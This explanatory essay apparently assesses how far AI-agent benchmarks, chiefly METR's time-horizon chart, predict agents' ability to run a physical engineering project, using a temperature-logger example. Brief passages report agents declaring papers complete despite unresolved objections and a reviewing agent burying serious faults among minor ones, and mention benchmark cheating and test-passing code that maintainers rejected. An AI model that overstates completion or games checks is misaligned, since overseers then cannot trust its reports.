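The agents had particular trouble deciding when they were done. They could ask a separate reviewing agent for an opinion, and it never recommended acceptance. One agent still declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The reviewing agent had raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave the serious and minor points similar weight.

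In the July test of freelance work, a critic improved the results. A critic probably helps most when the worker can fix each fault separately, as with a badly lit picture, and less when the whole approach is wrong.

To check whether the software was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses, although the agent did find and use a real set of shifted data.

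Two questions are a small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have encouraged weak papers. Stronger models have appeared since.

The first three failures may matter less for the logger, because the customer specified the temperature, the battery life and the number of units. But losing track of time, money and instructions would be just as harmful in an engineering project.

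### Signs of a missed consequence

A manager who hears about the new sensor can't redo all the agent's work, but several signs would reveal that the agent has overlooked something:

- The old part number still appears in a current file. Searching for it takes seconds.
- A result that depends on the sensor is older than the change. If the battery calculation dates from the sixth week, nobody has redone it.
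- A number that should have moved hasn't. The firmware now waits longer, but the average current is still exactly 0.100 mA.
- The sensor or board version in the test report differs from the one on the purchase order.
- Two files give different next steps. The task list might have the agent waiting for B's answer about accuracy, although the answer arrived on Tuesday.
- The agent reports that nothing else needs to change but can't list what it checked.
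- All the files agree on a figure, but nobody can trace it to a datasheet or a measurement. The agent may have copied the same mistake everywhere.

An evaluator can use the substitution as a test by announcing the new sensor after the agent has finished the logger, then checking which of the purchase order, parts list, firmware, battery calculation, lid drawing and test report the agent corrects without a reminder. In a second run, the evaluator could announce that the manufacturer has merely renamed the old sensor. An agent that then repeats every test wastes the customer's money, because only the part number in the files needs to change.

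## What coding benchmarks reveal about this work and what they miss

Some people expect agents to run whole engineering projects soon because agents already complete long software tasks. They usually point to a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the best scores on the chart, and calls it only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the global stock market.

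The argument is easy to apply to the temperature logger. Suppose the whole project would take one engineer 1,000 hours. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 would then take

$$3.6 \times \log_2 \frac{1000}{40} \approx 16.7\ \text{months},$$

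so an agent could deliver the logger by the spring of 2028. This forecast assumes that METR's figures are accurate, that its tasks resemble ordinary software work, and that buying, testing and building improve along the same curve.

### What METR's time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts an agent using the model will succeed half the time. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, looks for cheating and fits a curve to the results. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them.

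The curve has roughly the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a horizon of 40 hours and an invented $b$ of 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks would be enough to distort them.

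On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance of success therefore doesn't mean that a second attempt will probably work. A customer whose project is like the tasks that always fail gains nothing from paying for more attempts.

The table gives horizons reported by Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the latest one from Faisal.

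| Model | Released | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The recent values are very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and going from the low end to the high end would take more than a year at the current rate of doubling. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show the limit of the model's ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

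*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new set includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times people need for them as estimates, and an estimate of a week's work is less reliable than a timed attempt.

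The horizons also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average programmer, and the true growth is faster.

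The logger forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the horizon. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, it must double once more, which delays delivery by only 3.6 months. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released between 2019 and 2025, and at that rate an agent would not deliver the logger until the summer of 2029.

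An agent may also need a horizon well below 1,000 hours to deliver the logger, if somebody can divide the work and check the pieces. Agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, a huge project, by dividing it into statements that a computer could check one by one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Inspecting 1,000 finished loggers can be divided in this way, but working out everything that a late change of sensor affects can't, because each correction can reveal the next problem.

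### From a passed test to usable software

A high score doesn't guarantee usable work even in software. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* reports that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, rejected half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. They cited poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions. Kapoor and colleagues put the share at more than half. If an agent passes the tests on 80% of the tasks and maintainers would accept half of those solutions, it produces usable solutions for 40% of the tasks.

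Such a repair might copy a function that already exists elsewhere in the project. It works, but the next programmer who changes the function has to find both copies. A maintainer would normally point this out and let the contributor fix it, so an agent that could respond to reviews would probably do better than 40%. Mechanical design has the same problem. In CADWorld, for example, agents built parts that engineers couldn't edit.

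METR has found similar weaknesses in its own work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In one project described by Kapoor and colleagues, hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents spent a week writing a web browser. They produced more than a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple pages but was far from ready for the public.

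OpenAI's internal figures allow a more direct comparison. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a 40-hour horizon and a $b$ of 1, the curve predicts about 93% for a three-hour task and 87% for a six-hour one.

Much of this gap may come from how well people already know the tasks. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume specialists who are ten times as fast, its three-hour tasks would take METR's testers 30 hours and its six-hour tasks 60. The curve then predicts 57% and 40%, much closer to the 46% and 35% that OpenAI reports.

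The same correction doesn't fully explain the failures on short tasks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, so correcting for a tenfold difference in human speed still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Unclear requests and unwritten facts can make an agent fail even on a short task, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

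OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents aren't always better at coding than at other work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The coding rate may be lower simply because those tasks were longer, but "coding" is evidently too broad a category to predict whether an agent will succeed.

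### How much work the benchmarks cover

*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, reports that agent benchmarks as a group cover 56.5% of work activities. The researchers collected more than 10,000 examples from 43 benchmarks and compiled a list of 5,806 activities that people do on computers, based on the US government's database of occupations. They then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to match each example to every activity it involved. For instance, a task to write a sorting program would match the activity of writing and maintaining software.

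An activity counts as covered here if some benchmark contains a matching example, whether or not agents can do the activity or the example tests it well. A single task that asked an agent to e-mail a supplier for a price could cover obtaining quotes, even if every agent failed it or the supplier never haggled. The percentage also gives rare and common activities equal weight. And because the list contains only computer work, the uncovered 43.5% leaves out physical tasks such as breaking plastic bars in a cold chamber.

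The number of examples shows the imbalance better. An example can match several occupations, so the groups in the table overlap.

| Occupations | Matching examples | US employees | Examples per million employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 million | About 1,660 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 million | About 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11 million | About 61 |

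The 43 benchmarks together covered 85.4% of 41 skills, a much higher share than for activities, because the skills are broad. One of them is "Working with computers", which almost any agent benchmark involves. Quoting the skills figure instead of the activities figure can make the benchmarks look far more complete.

### Why coding ability may carry over

Agents can do a lot of engineering by writing scripts, which is how they got their best results in EngiWorld. In one circuit project, Claude wrote its own program to work out paths for the copper tracks. An agent that can write such tools doesn't have to wait for a software company to add the feature it needs. Coding also requires habits that are useful elsewhere, such as reading documentation, testing a guess and keeping files consistent.

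The same general models have also improved quickly at physical design, as Claude did on PCB Gym. Better coding may not have caused this improvement, because Anthropic worked with Diode specifically on circuit design. If coding ability does carry over, agents should also improve at jobs that nobody trains them to do. If the gains come from training on circuit boards, progress on each new job may have to wait until a company builds training tasks for it.

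Robot control provides somewhat better evidence of transfer. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier models at controlling robots, including on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and only Anthropic knows what was in the training data. Controlling a simulated robot well also doesn't show that the model could clamp a cold plastic bar straight.

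### What code tests leave out

Models are easiest to train in fields where a program can check the answer. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) observed that new training methods had brought the most striking gains in these fields. They also warned that developers sometimes optimise for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

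METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A designer needs similar judgement to decide whether five broken bars are enough evidence or whether a supplier's excuse is believable, although neither METR task is close to engineering.

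Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. Part of the argument relies on differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real work. Several of these differences would affect the logger.

| METR's tasks | The logger project |
|---|---|
| A program can score every result | Nobody knows for months whether a cheaper sensor was the right choice |
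| The agent deals with no other agents | The supplier wants a higher price and hides its lowest one |
| Few require careful use of a scarce resource | There may be only two prototype boards |
| Very few punish mistakes | A slipping probe can destroy one of the boards |

Coding benchmarks also miss physical variation, because copies of a program are identical, unlike moulded cases. They miss tacit knowledge too, the know-how that people use without writing it down. For example, an experienced buyer may know that a certain supplier usually takes six weeks when it quotes four. METR avoids tasks that depend on such knowledge so that it can compare agents fairly with newly hired people. That makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes one of the main advantages of an experienced engineer.

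Agents do worse at some tasks that are still close to coding, such as the chip repairs in Phoenix-bench, than at the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The Phoenix-bench repairs were also larger, which may explain part of the gap.

However, the absence of a difficulty from a benchmark doesn't show that agents would fail at it. METR's tasks involve no bargaining, yet agents haggled quite successfully with simulated suppliers. Witkin's objections are convincing reasons not to extend the chart to the logger, but they aren't evidence that the forecast is too early. If the chart doesn't apply to the logger, agents could also be ready sooner than forecast.

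### A lower level, a slower rate or no measurement

People who doubt that agents can do non-coding work may mean that agents are worse at it today, that they are improving at it more slowly, or that nobody has measured it. These claims have very different consequences. Suppose the horizon in software is 40 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon in hardware debugging is 2.5 hours, one-sixteenth as long. The table shows what happens if the debugging horizon also doubles every four months, and what happens if it doubles every eight. All the figures are invented.

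| | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Debugging, same rate | 2.5 hours | 20 hours | 160 hours |
| Debugging, half the rate | 2.5 hours | 7 hours | 20 hours |

If the debugging horizon grows at the same rate as the software horizon, it will stay 16 months behind, because a factor of 16 is four doublings of four months each. If it grows at half that rate, the ratio between the two horizons will rise from 16 to 128 in two years. A single test today can't distinguish between these cases.

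There is good evidence that AI agents' ability levels differ between kinds of work. METR found different time horizons in different fields and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In Hong's test of ordinary office work, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though they lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Low scores on engineering benchmarks are weaker evidence, because many of those benchmarks have no human scores for comparison, and a score of 50% is good if engineers would get 55%.

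The evidence that progress is slower outside coding is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores also suggests fast progress outside coding, even if bigger budgets explain part of the rise.

OpenAI's tasks also suggest fast growth. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on the tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight. On the curve with a $b$ of 1, the odds of success are proportional to the horizon, so the horizon grew by a factor of

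$$\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.23/0.77} \approx 2.9 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{0.35/0.65}{0.13/0.87} \approx 3.6.$$

Either factor corresponds to a doubling every four or five months, only a little slower than METR's 3.6.

But reliability seems to improve more slowly. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' average accuracy has risen much faster than their reliability. For the logger, reliability is probably the better guide, because the customer needs every stage to work. None of these figures covers work with physical objects, so it is unclear whether agents are improving as fast at debugging boards as at programming.

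The lack of measurement will probably get worse. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At that rate, one engineer's attempt at the whole logger project would cost at least $50,000, not counting parts. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would give up weeks of their time for such tests, and expects a growing gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones that matter.

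Single jobs are much easier to measure. An evaluator could plant the same fault in several loggers, time a few engineers finding it, and give the same job to two agents, one using this year's model and one using last year's. The engineers' times would allow comparison with software results, and the difference between the two models would give a first estimate of the rate of improvement. With several faults of varying difficulty, the evaluator could calculate a time horizon for debugging, as METR does for code.
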